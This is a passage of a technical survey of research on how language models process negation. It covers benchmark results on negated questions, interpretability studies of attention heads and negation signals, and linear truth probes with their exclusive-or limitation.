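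The same reasoning applies to a model that ignores "not" when choosing between "bird" and "tree". It treats "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" alike, so it is wrong at least half the time across the two. BERT got exactly half of Ettinger's simple sentences wrong, which is consistent with this. But the theorem implies errors only for models that can't use "not", and BERT's success with labeled examples suggests that it could use it.

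BERT correctly completed "Havana is the capital of" with "Cuba", so its error about Havana doesn't come from a missing fact either. Kalai and colleagues would attribute such an error to a poor model, one that can't represent the rule or hasn't learned it well. They give counting letters as an example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

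## Do larger and newer models still ignore negation?

The first tests of negation used models with a few hundred million parameters. The first studies of much larger models seemed to show that they make more errors like "Birds cannot fly", although larger models should make fewer if these are errors of generalization.

### History: scaling results from 2022 and 2023

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on nine standard datasets of questions and unfinished texts. For each item, one prompt asked for a correct answer or a natural ending, and another asked for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending. Larger models tended to do better on the ordinary prompts and worse on the reversed ones. The average of the two stayed near 50%, the score a model would get by choosing the same answer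 both times. With the best method they tried for improving the results, the models still scored about 31 points below three 13-year-olds.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on. One of the 11 winning entries, NeQA, adds "not" to multiple-choice questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of ___?" with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Many of the larger ones scored below 50% because they tended to choose answers like "dog". People who checked a sample agreed with 98% of the intended answers, so the odd wording did not confuse them.

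These scores could fall even if larger models were no worse at processing "not". *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) divides the task into two skills, knowing the answer to the original question and distinguishing the negated question from the original. In the paper's tests, the first skill improved steadily with model size, while the second stayed low and then rose sharply.

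A simplified calculation shows how the two skills combine. Suppose that there are two options, that a model answers the original question correctly with probability a, and that it switches to the other option with probability s when "not" is added. If switching doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right, then

accuracy on negated questions = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

A model that never switches has an accuracy of 1 − a, so learning more about beagles lowers its accuracy. If s is 0.2, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the accuracy from 0.44 to 0.26. Raising a improves accuracy only when s is above one half. For example, when a is 0.9 and s is 0.8, the accuracy is 0.74.

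The trend partly reversed at even larger model sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, a base model, on NeQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four model sizes.

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| One solved example first | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
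| Same example, with reasoning steps | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Given only the question, the largest model did better than the 62-billion-parameter version but still scored below chance. When the example included reasoning steps, the model wrote out its own steps before answering, and the largest version reached 89%. PaLM had evidently learned enough about "not" from predicting text to answer most of these questions, but it did not reliably use what it had learned when it had to answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues also found that when the prompt included examples with reasoning, performance rose with size in all four model families they tested.

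*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tested negation in longer texts. Paid workers took Wikipedia passages containing a negation and wrote three new versions of each, one that paraphrased the negated statement, one that changed what the negation applied to, and one that removed the negation. They also wrote questions about what the negated statement implied. The best model answered a question correctly for all four versions of a passage 42% of the time, compared with 81% for people.

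*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarizes two more studies. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. Larger models were no more sensitive to negation, and sometimes less, unless they had further training to follow instructions. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero et al., 2023) contains about 400,000 sentences. Further training on negation improved the models' results but did not fully solve the problem.

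### Repeated answers in 2026

The most extensive recent results come from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), which uses 105,048 pairs of prompts built from six existing benchmarks. The prompts in each pair differ only in a negation, as in "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Other pairs use "n't", "never" or "by no means" instead of "not".

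The study tested eight post-trained models on about half of the pairs, giving each model the two prompts separately. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer after the negation in 37% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the model. The table shows this rate for two commercial models and the best open model.

| Source of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemma 3 27B |
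|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (questions about general facts) | 44.7% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| RippleEdits (sentences about general facts, to complete) | 56.4% | 49.0% | 55.2% |
| PhantomWiki (invented people) | 60.9% | 33.0% | 29.9% |
| SynthWorlds (invented worlds) | 68.4% | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| GQA (images) | 38.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| PTR (images) | 42.9% | 31.4% | 27.5% |
| Average | 52.0% | 39.7% | 37.4% |

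Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average, 71.1%, though it could be run only on the four text-based tests. When the models changed their answers, the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid, in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the model.

Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models repeated themselves less. The average rate fell from 60.9% with 4 billion parameters to 52.6% with 12 billion and 37.4% with 27 billion. Comparisons between models are approximate because each model's rate covers only the questions it first answered correctly. Those questions differed between models and made up 32% to 54% of the original set.

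The sentences from RippleEdits are the closest to the early cloze tests. A model that repeats its answer in "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___" makes a false statement about a footballer. All eight models repeated their answers more often on these sentences than on PopQA's questions. The two sources cover different facts, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference, but some newer models clearly still produce false completions.

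The results for invented people and for images are harder to explain by resemblance to common true sentences. The answer to "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" depends on documents about a made-up family, and "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" depends on a picture. The training text is unlikely to contain either fact, yet GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 61% of the PhantomWiki cases. The cause of these errors must therefore also apply to information the model has only just received.

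The researchers tested the tendency to repeat more confident answers only on the six open models, and its strength varied between them. They measured confidence as the average log probability of an answer's tokens. The hobby tests showed a similar pattern.

In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models also changed their answer less often after a negation when the original answer was their most common reply to negated questions of that type. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country would be right for Spain but wrong for France. The researchers' analysis of the models' internals suggests that the models weaken the original answer and promote a default one, whether or not the two are the same.

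The answer change rate includes changed answers that are false, so the share of correct answers could be lower than the rate. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, also judged whether answers were the same. This probably had little effect on the rates, because its judgments matched those of human annotators 98% of the time in a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers.

A more important uncertainty is whether the models could reason before they answered. According to the paper's appendix, the open models always chose the most probable next token, but the appendix gives no reasoning settings for any model. Reasoning could make a large difference, since PaLM improved from 62% to 89% when it wrote out reasoning steps. The results therefore don't show how often GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 would repeat "Madrid" after reasoning about the question.

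### True-or-false judgments

The results differ when researchers ask a model whether a statement is true. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 235 claims from academic articles about syntax. They made two false versions of each claim, one by adding a negation and one by changing the content. For example, one true claim was that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject (a subject in a particular grammatical case), and they changed "absolutive" to "ergative".

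GPT-5.2 rejected 89.0% of the false claims with an added negation and 92.3% of the other false claims, but it accepted only about 52% of the true ones. A model that labeled every claim false would reject all the false ones, so the rejection rates alone don't show that GPT-5.2 handled "not" correctly.

GPT-5.2 accepted 51.5% of the true claims but only 11.0% of their negations. If it had ignored "not", the two figures would have been about the same. Catalán Gris and Gerdes also showed the model each true claim next to its negation and asked which was more accurate. It chose the true claim 77.0% of the time when that claim came first and 73.2% when it came second. A model that ignored negation would be expected to choose it 50% of the time.

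Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the low acceptance of true claims mainly to caution rather than lack of knowledge. GPT-5.2 accepted more of them (68.5%) when it judged claims in lists of ten. But these were specialist claims, and some depend on a particular theory of grammar, so lack of knowledge could also have lowered acceptance. The model would probably accept a familiar claim such as "Birds can fly" more readily.

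Hasan and colleagues found a similar preference for one answer in many other models. They asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about simple inferences, such as whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" or on those whose correct answer was "no", whichever was lower. Only nine models scored above 50%. When the researchers left out the negated questions, the number rose only to ten, so negation was not the main reason for the low scores.

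*Not What You Meant* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on sets of formal rules that contain negation. Such rules can form loops, as when a permit is valid if it is not suspended, and suspended if it is not valid. These rules allow two consistent outcomes, and logicians have several ways of deciding what follows. When the prompt did not specify one, both models used the same approach, which included answering "cannot be determined" when the consistent outcomes disagreed. This suggests that they do not simply ignore "not", at least when a task is plainly about logic.

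### Could the models be misreading the question?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost any answer would be correct. A model might reasonably treat the question as a mistake and answer the one people normally ask. The answer "Madrid" would then result from misreading the question, not from treating a false statement as true.

The October 2026 benchmark doesn't rule this out. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen the negated questions, and told it to check the grammar but not to reject questions for sounding unnatural. The screening removed 17% of the questions, mostly because the negation had changed the meaning in an unintended way, as "never" can by adding a sense of time. But questions as odd as "What is by no means the capital of India?" remained. Three of the researchers inspected a sample of 240 questions and agreed that nearly all were unambiguous,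 but they didn't try to answer them. The paper has no human results for comparison, so nobody knows how often people in a hurry would also ignore the negation.

Some of the best evidence for misreading comes from Hasan and colleagues, who compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" The two questions have the same literal answer, but English speakers often use the second to invite agreement, and "yes" then means that the statement is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the literally correct answer 78.5% of the time with "incorrect" and only 17.5% with "not correct". It answered "yes" to 23.5% of the first kind of question and 84.5% of the second. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped similarly, from 78.1% to 20.8%. Both models could evidently handle negation in the first wording, and their answers to the second fit its use as a request for agreement.

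Models also sometimes correct text that looks wrong. In another task from McKenzie and colleagues' contest, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including spelling mistakes, and larger models more often fixed the mistakes. Jang and colleagues suggested that large models might similarly treat a negation as a grammatical error and ignore it, though they did not test this.

Misreading is a less convincing explanation for the multiple-choice results. A question about what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, is hard to misread. PaLM's results also suggest that clearer instructions are not enough. One solved example should have made the task clear, but it raised the 62-billion-parameter version's score by less than four points. Adding reasoning steps to that example raised the score by almost 37 more. Wei and colleagues scored the two prompts differently, comparing the probabilities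 of the options for the first and reading the written answer for the second, but such a large gain probably reflects a real benefit from reasoning.

The wording of the negation can also determine whether a model repeats its answer. In one analysis of Gemma 3 12B's answers to 400 factual questions, the model repeated its answer with some forms of negation and changed it with others on 150 of the questions. The model may misread some forms more easily than others, or negation may have too weak an effect to change an answer the model strongly favors.

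A false belief about Spain is the least likely explanation, because the researchers counted a repetition only if the model had already named Madrid as the capital. A more direct test would be to ask the same model whether "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true. If it answered "false" but still gave "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital, that would show that it could apply "not" to this fact and that the form of the question had caused the error.

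## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have lost track of "not", or "not" may have lowered the score of "Madrid", but not enough to change the answer. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to tell these cases apart by examining the calculations inside models.

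### Layers, attention heads and switching parts off

Each layer of a Transformer updates the internal state of every token in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. A layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies more information from the tokens with higher weights. For example, one head might carry information from "not" to the word after it. In the second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's state separately.

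Both steps add their output to the existing state, so the last token ends up with a sum:

final state = initial state + attention outputs of all layers + MLP outputs of all layers

The model converts this sum into a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If one word's score is d higher than another's, the first word is e^d times as likely. Because the final state is a sum, one part of the model can raise a word's score while another lowers it.

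Researchers can switch off part of a model to find out what it does, a method called ablation. If the model then does worse at a task, the part was helping, and if it does better, the part was hurting its performance. A related method, called patching, runs the model on one sentence but replaces a part's output with its output from another sentence. For example, researchers might run "Birds cannot" with one attention head's output taken from "Birds can". Careful researchers also do the same to randomly chosen parts for comparison, because almost any damage can change a model's predictions.

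The results can depend heavily on the choice of sentences. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, traced the effect of negation in GPT-2 Small mostly to a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching off these heads raised their measure of the effect on sentences they built from templates, but slightly lowered it on an outside set of 360 sentence pairs. The heads evidently affect how the model responds to negation, but it is unclear whether they help. The measure is also odd because it counts a result as good when negation makes the same word more likely, even though that would be a mistake for "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly".

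### The right direction, but not far enough

The most detailed study of base models is *How Language Models Process Negation* by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They wrote 81 questions by hand, expanded the set to 162 with GPT-4, and worded each question four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". For each pair, they chose one word that fits the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one that fits the negated prompt, such as "dog".

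Let d be the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog". The two measures are then:

accuracy on negated prompts = share of pairs in which d(negated) > 0

sensitivity to negation = share of pairs in which d(negated) > d(affirmative)

Accuracy on affirmative prompts is the share of those prompts for which d(affirmative) is below zero. A model can pass a test of sensitivity but fail one of accuracy, as an invented pair of scores shows.

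| Prompt | Score of "frog" | Score of "dog" | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___ | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___ | 6 | 5 | −1 |

Adding "not" raises d from −6 to −1, so the pair counts toward sensitivity. "Frog" goes from about 400 times as likely as "dog" to less than three times as likely. But d stays below zero, so the model still gives "frog" the higher probability and gets the negated prompt wrong.

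Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in all six base models they tested, each with roughly seven billion parameters. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, and their sensitivity was 95% to 98%. Using "dog" rather than another animal that isn't an amphibian made little difference. When the researchers averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts rose only to between 53% and 64%, and sensitivity was at least 97%.

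A model can score high on sensitivity even if each shift is tiny. To check that the shifts were not random, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with arbitrary words 500 times, and the average shift was always smaller than with the real answers. This check doesn't rule out the possibility that "not" simply makes a model less certain, which would narrow the lead of "frog" even if the model made no use of what "not" means.

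### Late layers that favor associated words

Better evidence that the models use "not" comes from switching off attention in their later layers. Zhou and colleagues did this by limiting each head to the current token and an uninformative marker at the start of the text. Heads already give these two tokens 64% to 80% of their weight on average, so the change should be less disruptive than it sounds. They switched off attention in every layer from a starting layer to the last, and tried each possible starting layer. The table shows the best result for each model.

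| Model | Negated prompts, normal model | Negated prompts, late attention off | Starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal. If "not" only made the models less certain, accuracy on negated prompts should not rise much above 50%. The earlier layers must therefore contain some information about which answer fits, and attention in the later layers counteracts it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this counteracting effect to "shortcut" heads, which promote words that often occur with "amphibian" even when the prompt contains "not".

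The experiment narrows the problem to a range of layers but not to individual heads, because the researchers switched off all the heads in a layer together. They also chose the best starting layer and measured the gain on the same prompts, so the true gain may be a little smaller. About a third of the answers to negated prompts were still wrong, so late attention can't be the only cause of the errors.

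In Llama 3.1, the layers where attention helps the model handle negation are close to those where it hurts. Switching off attention in only a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while doing so around layer 17 raised it. Switching it off in much later layers had little effect.

The bias toward associated words comes from training on text prediction, since none of the six models had any post-training. To see when it arises, Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then rose and leveled off. Apparently the model first learned that "frog" goes with "amphibian" and only later to make better use of "not". This order is expected if learning common associations reduces the loss much more than learning to use "not". But the researchers tracked the model's accuracy rather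 than the heads, so they did not directly observe when the shortcut heads formed.

### Suppressing a concept or constructing its opposite

A model can recall many facts by adding up associations. In "The Colosseum is in the country of ___", both "Colosseum" and "country" make "Italy" more likely. "Not" can't contribute this way, because it can go with any concept and doesn't favor any particular answer. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", the model has to combine "not" with "amphibian".

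Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could handle "not an amphibian". It could raise the scores of all animals and then lower those of amphibians, which they call suppression. Or it could first build a representation of "not an amphibian", perhaps something close to "mammal", and use that to raise the scores of suitable animals. Earlier work on model internals had pointed to suppression. For example, *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes "negative heads" in GPT-2 Small that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular words.

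Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the last token of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from that token's state whether the prompt contained "not", though this doesn't show what the model did with the information. Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers replaced the middle layers' attention outputs with those from the affirmative prompt, the model often switched from the right answer to the wrong one. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that the attention heads with the largest effect on negation tasks were in the middle to late layers of two other models.

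To see what these middle layers contribute, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to word scores to the output of a single part. In the attention outputs, "solid" scored high when the prompt contained "not a gas", "America" when it contained "not in Asia", and "inland" when it contained "not located near the ocean". Another language model checked the ten highest-scoring words in each of layers 10 to 18 and found at least one related to the negated phrase for more than 80% of the prompts.

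The researchers looked for suppression the same way, by checking which words' scores the attention outputs lowered most. After "not in Europe", these included "Europeans" and "europe". The judging model identified words related to the negated concept for more than 30% of the prompts. In Llama 3.1, the evidence for both mechanisms peaked at layer 14, where switching off attention also did the most harm. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

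The examples are convincing, but the comparison between 80% and 30% is less so. Far more words relate to "not in Asia" than to "Asia", so a search is more likely to find a match for "not in Asia" by chance. The search for construction also covered up to 90 words per prompt, and one sample judgment counted "Remaining" as related to "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the same search would find such words after affirmative prompts.

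They also examined the MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25, which turn the middle layers' output into a particular answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split each MLP's output into simpler features. On a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature favored "Windows" and ".exe". But they found such features for only eight of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected.

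### When the model has to avoid an answer it knows

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, the study in which models often repeated answers such as "Madrid", also looked inside four post-trained models. The main analysis used Gemma 3 12B and cases in which it succeeded, for example by changing "Madrid" to "Paris". The researchers measured the gap between the two answers:

g = log P("Paris") − log P("Madrid")

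They then patched one part of the model at a time and calculated how far the gap g moved back toward its value for the ordinary question. A shift of 100% would mean the patch had undone the whole effect of "not" on g.

Patching the direct path from "not" to the end of the prompt shifted the gap by only 1.3%. The path from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", had an effect of 15.1%, mainly in layers 8 to 11. The path from those words to the end of the prompt had an effect of 21.9%, mainly in layers 22 to 25. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, information about "not" seems to pass through other words before it affects the prediction.

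Negation changed the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction for questions with quite different answers. The average similarity between the individual changes and their mean was 0.853, where 1 is exactly the same direction. The researchers call this direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the model's state, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

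The evidence for this signal is weaker outside the Gemma family. At the layers chosen to compare the models, subtracting the signal raised the rate of original answers from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. The rate hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B, although subtracting the signal at earlier layers had more effect.

Work on translation provides independent evidence for such a signal. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for negated and affirmative sentences. They then added this difference to the model's state, or subtracted it, while the model translated other sentences. In six post-trained models, this switched the translation between affirmative and negative in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language. Random changes of the same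 size never added a negation, and they removed one in at most 8% of cases. A difference calculated from English sentences also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese ones, so the signal is not tied to the English word "not".

The models in that study almost always preserved negation when they translated normally. A model that is translating has the whole sentence in its input and doesn't have to avoid a remembered answer such as "Madrid". This fits the idea that models can represent negation well and still fail when it conflicts with a strong association. However, translation also differs from answering questions in other ways.

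After the negation signal appears, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* describes three changes:

- **Weaker retrieval of the original answer.** Some heads normally draw on "Spain" and support "Madrid". After a negation, they give "Spain" less weight.
- **Support for the right kind of answer.** Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- **Promotion of a favored alternative.** Certain neurons, the individual units of the MLPs, favor particular answers, such as "Paris".

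The neurons tend to favor the same few answers whatever the original answer was, and the model does not reliably exclude the original from them. This could explain why models are more likely to repeat an answer when it is also their default.

To test these parts, the researchers restored their outputs to what they had been without the negation.

| Parts restored | Shift toward the original answer | Shift with random parts |
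|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

The selected parts clearly matter, but they account for only about a third of negation's effect on the gap. The description of the neurons as promoting an alternative is also incomplete. Doubling their response to negation lowered the log probability of the original answer by 8.26 and that of the alternative by 1.06, so the larger response worked mainly by suppressing the original answer.

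When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. In successful cases, one head in layer 31 cut the weight it gave to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. In failures, the weight started at 38.1% and fell only to 17.2%. Doubling the neurons' response stopped the model from repeating its answer in about 41% of the failures. Removing what five heads drew from words such as "Spain" stopped it in only about 5%.

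### Where the two accounts differ

Zhou and colleagues argue that models process negation correctly and that separate heads in later layers then override the result. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* finds a weakness in the processing itself, which may suppress the original answer too little or promote the answer it should exclude. The papers also differ on how a model reaches a good answer. One emphasizes a representation built from "not" and the negated phrase, the other suppression combined with a default.

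The difference in prompts could explain much of this. "Not a gas" leaves liquids and solids, so a model can build something useful from it, whereas "not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite and leaves every other city, so a default city is a reasonable choice. The answer to avoid also comes from a different source, since the word "amphibian" in the prompt directly suggests "frog", while "Madrid" depends on a specific fact about Spain. The models differed too. Zhou and colleagues used base models, and the other researchers used post-trained ones.

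The two accounts may also partly describe the same heads. The head in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B is about two-thirds of the way through the model, a depth at which Zhou and colleagues found harmful attention in other models. When the model fails, this head still draws on "Spain" more than it should, which could be described as either a shortcut or a correction that is too weak. However, removing the contributions of five such heads helped much less than switching off all late attention did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Neither paper reports switching off late attention in a single model on both kinds of prompts, which would allow a direct comparison.

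### Association against negation

Despite their differences, both papers are evidence that models respond to "not". In the models they studied, "not" changes the internal states, usually in a way that favors a better answer. But associations also affect the scores, often more strongly. In the invented example, "frog" starts with a lead of 6 over "dog", and "not" reduces that lead by 5, so "frog" still leads by 1 despite the model's strong response to the negation.

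A similar conflict occurs when people tell a model to avoid a word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told models "do not mention X" and measured the probability of X. They switched off heads one at a time and found that about 30% of the heads made the forbidden word less likely and 27% made it more likely. Early layers mostly suppressed the word, while some heads in the middle layers promoted it. The prompts were instructions rather than statements of fact, so the results aren't direct evidence about sentences like "Birds cannot fly".

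If negation and association compete, a stronger association should be harder to overcome. This fits the finding that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. But the internal evidence for this explanation is incomplete. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* measured how much support the original answer received from the heads that normally retrieve it. It did not show that this support was stronger in failures for any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker. The extra confidence may come from other parts of the model.

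These results change one step in the argument from resemblance, which assumed that the model makes similar predictions after "Birds cannot" and "Birds can" because the two produce similar internal states. In the models studied here, the states are easy to tell apart from an early layer onward, but the word that fits the affirmative sentence can still get the highest score after the negated one. The false statement can therefore gain probability from its resemblance to the true one even when the model's internal states distinguish the two.

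## Do models represent truth, or only which words belong together?

If a model's internal states differ between "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly", they reflect the word "not", but they might still not mark the first statement as true and the second as false. Researchers look for such a marker with truth probes, using only the model's internal states to try to sort statements into true and false.

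### How to train a truth probe

Training a truth probe usually takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the internal state at one layer, usually for the last token, because only its state can draw on the whole statement.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the states, without changing the model.
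4. They test the probe on statements it has not seen.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + c

Here h is the state, w is the list of weights and c is a constant. The probe labels a statement true if the score is positive. Since w has as many numbers as the state, it also describes a direction in which a state can move. If the states for true and false statements separate along this direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

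A probe could pick up a pattern that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked for this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights.

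The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, but it may not represent truth. "Germany is a member of NATO" is true and "Germany is a member of OPEC" is false, but "Germany" also appears with "NATO" far more often than with "OPEC". A probe that detected only this association would classify both statements correctly. Adding "not" reverses the truth of each statement but doesn't change the association.

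| Statement | Do the names belong together? | Does it contain "not"? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany is a member of NATO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany is a member of OPEC | No | No | No |
| Germany is not a member of NATO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany is not a member of OPEC | No | Yes | Yes |

A statement in this table is true when exactly one of the two middle columns says "yes", a relation that logicians call "exclusive or".

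### Association without truth in older models

The first detailed version of this test came from Singh and colleagues, who proposed that sentences about different people obscure the meaning of "not". They used RoBERTa, a similar model called DeBERTa, and BERTNOT, a version of BERT with extra training that penalized it for giving the same answer with and without "not". Their statements came from Kassner and Schütze's negated facts. For the false ones, they used wrong answers that RoBERTa had predicted, so the errors were fairly plausible.

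They first checked whether the states encoded "not" at all. A linear probe trained on only 500 sentences identified negated ones with about 98% accuracy in all three models. When they replaced "not" with three random letters, accuracy fell to 50% in RoBERTa and DeBERTa, so the probe was not simply measuring sentence length. Nguyen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers of more recent models, which they used for translation, separated negated from affirmative sentences perfectly.

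The next test paired each statement with itself or with its negation, as in "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO." A linear probe distinguished contradictory pairs from matching ones with 94% accuracy in RoBERTa, 98% in DeBERTa and 90% in BERTNOT. The probe did little better than chance on the states that enter the first layer, so the layers must have compared the two sentences. But a model can make this comparison without knowing anything about Germany. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar process in language models that judge whether one statement follows from another. It proposes that the models combine whether the statements describe the same event with whether they have the same polarity, and the models' answers largely fit this proposal.

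Facts were harder. The table shows the accuracy of probes that predicted whether a statement was true from RoBERTa's states.

| Probe | Training statements | Affirmative test statements | Negated test statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 affirmative | 78% | 26% |
| Linear | 1,000 negated | 26% | 79% |
| Linear | 1,000 of each | 64% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 7,000 affirmative | 85% | 19% |
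| Small neural network | 7,000 of each | 85% | 85% |

An accuracy of 26% on negated statements is more informative than 50% would be. Half of the statements were true, so a probe that had found nothing relevant would be right about half the time. A probe that is wrong on three-quarters of them must have information about the right answer and use it backwards. This would happen if the probe ignored "not". Like a model that never switches its answer after a negation, it would then have an accuracy on negated statements of 100% minus its 78% accuracy on affirmative ones, or 22%, which is close to the actual 26%. The probe had learned mostly which names belong together. BERTNOT gave similar results, with 75% on affirmative statements and 19% on negated ones, so training it to change its answers after "not" had not made truth easier to read from its states.

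### The exclusive-or problem

Giving a linear probe both kinds of statement helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the states record association and negation separately. Let b be 1 if the names belong together and −1 if they don't, and let n be 1 if the statement contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't. The probe can then only weigh the two and add them:

score = u × b + v × n + c

The two kinds of true statement get the scores u − v + c and −u + v + c, and the two kinds of false statement get u + v + c and −u − v + c. Each pair adds up to 2c. A perfect probe would give the true pair a positive sum and the false pair a negative one, which is impossible because the sums are equal. The probe must therefore misclassify at least one of the four kinds, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% when there are equal numbers of each kind.

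The limit disappears if the model has already combined the two pieces of information, because the result can then have its own direction. Contradiction is also an exclusive or, since it depends on whether exactly one of the two sentences contains "not". The linear probes scored well above 75% on contradiction, so the models must have already combined the information. On facts, only the small neural network passed 75%, and it can combine the information itself.

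Singh and colleagues conclude that the models encode association and negation but don't use one to adjust the other. RoBERTa's states probably contained a weak signal of truth alongside the strong signal of association, because the linear probe scored 64% on affirmative statements and 64% on negated ones. Singh and colleagues treat 64% as a score that an approximation to exclusive or can reach, but that doesn't quite explain the result on both kinds of statement. A probe that adds up association and negation uses association in the same way for every statement, so if it beats chance on affirmative statements, it can't also beat chance on negated ones.

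### Separating truth from likelihood

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found the same failure in LLaMA 30B, a much larger model trained to predict the next token. They trained probes on affirmative statements about subjects such as animals and companies, and most of the probes did worse than chance on negated scientific facts. Adding negated statements about companies to the probes' training set helped surprisingly little.

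Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, agreed that such probes may have found something other than truth. They suspected "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simpler and more uniform statements than earlier studies had. One of their sets contained statements about which country a city is in, another contained statements about what a Spanish word means, and two more contained the same statements with "not" added.

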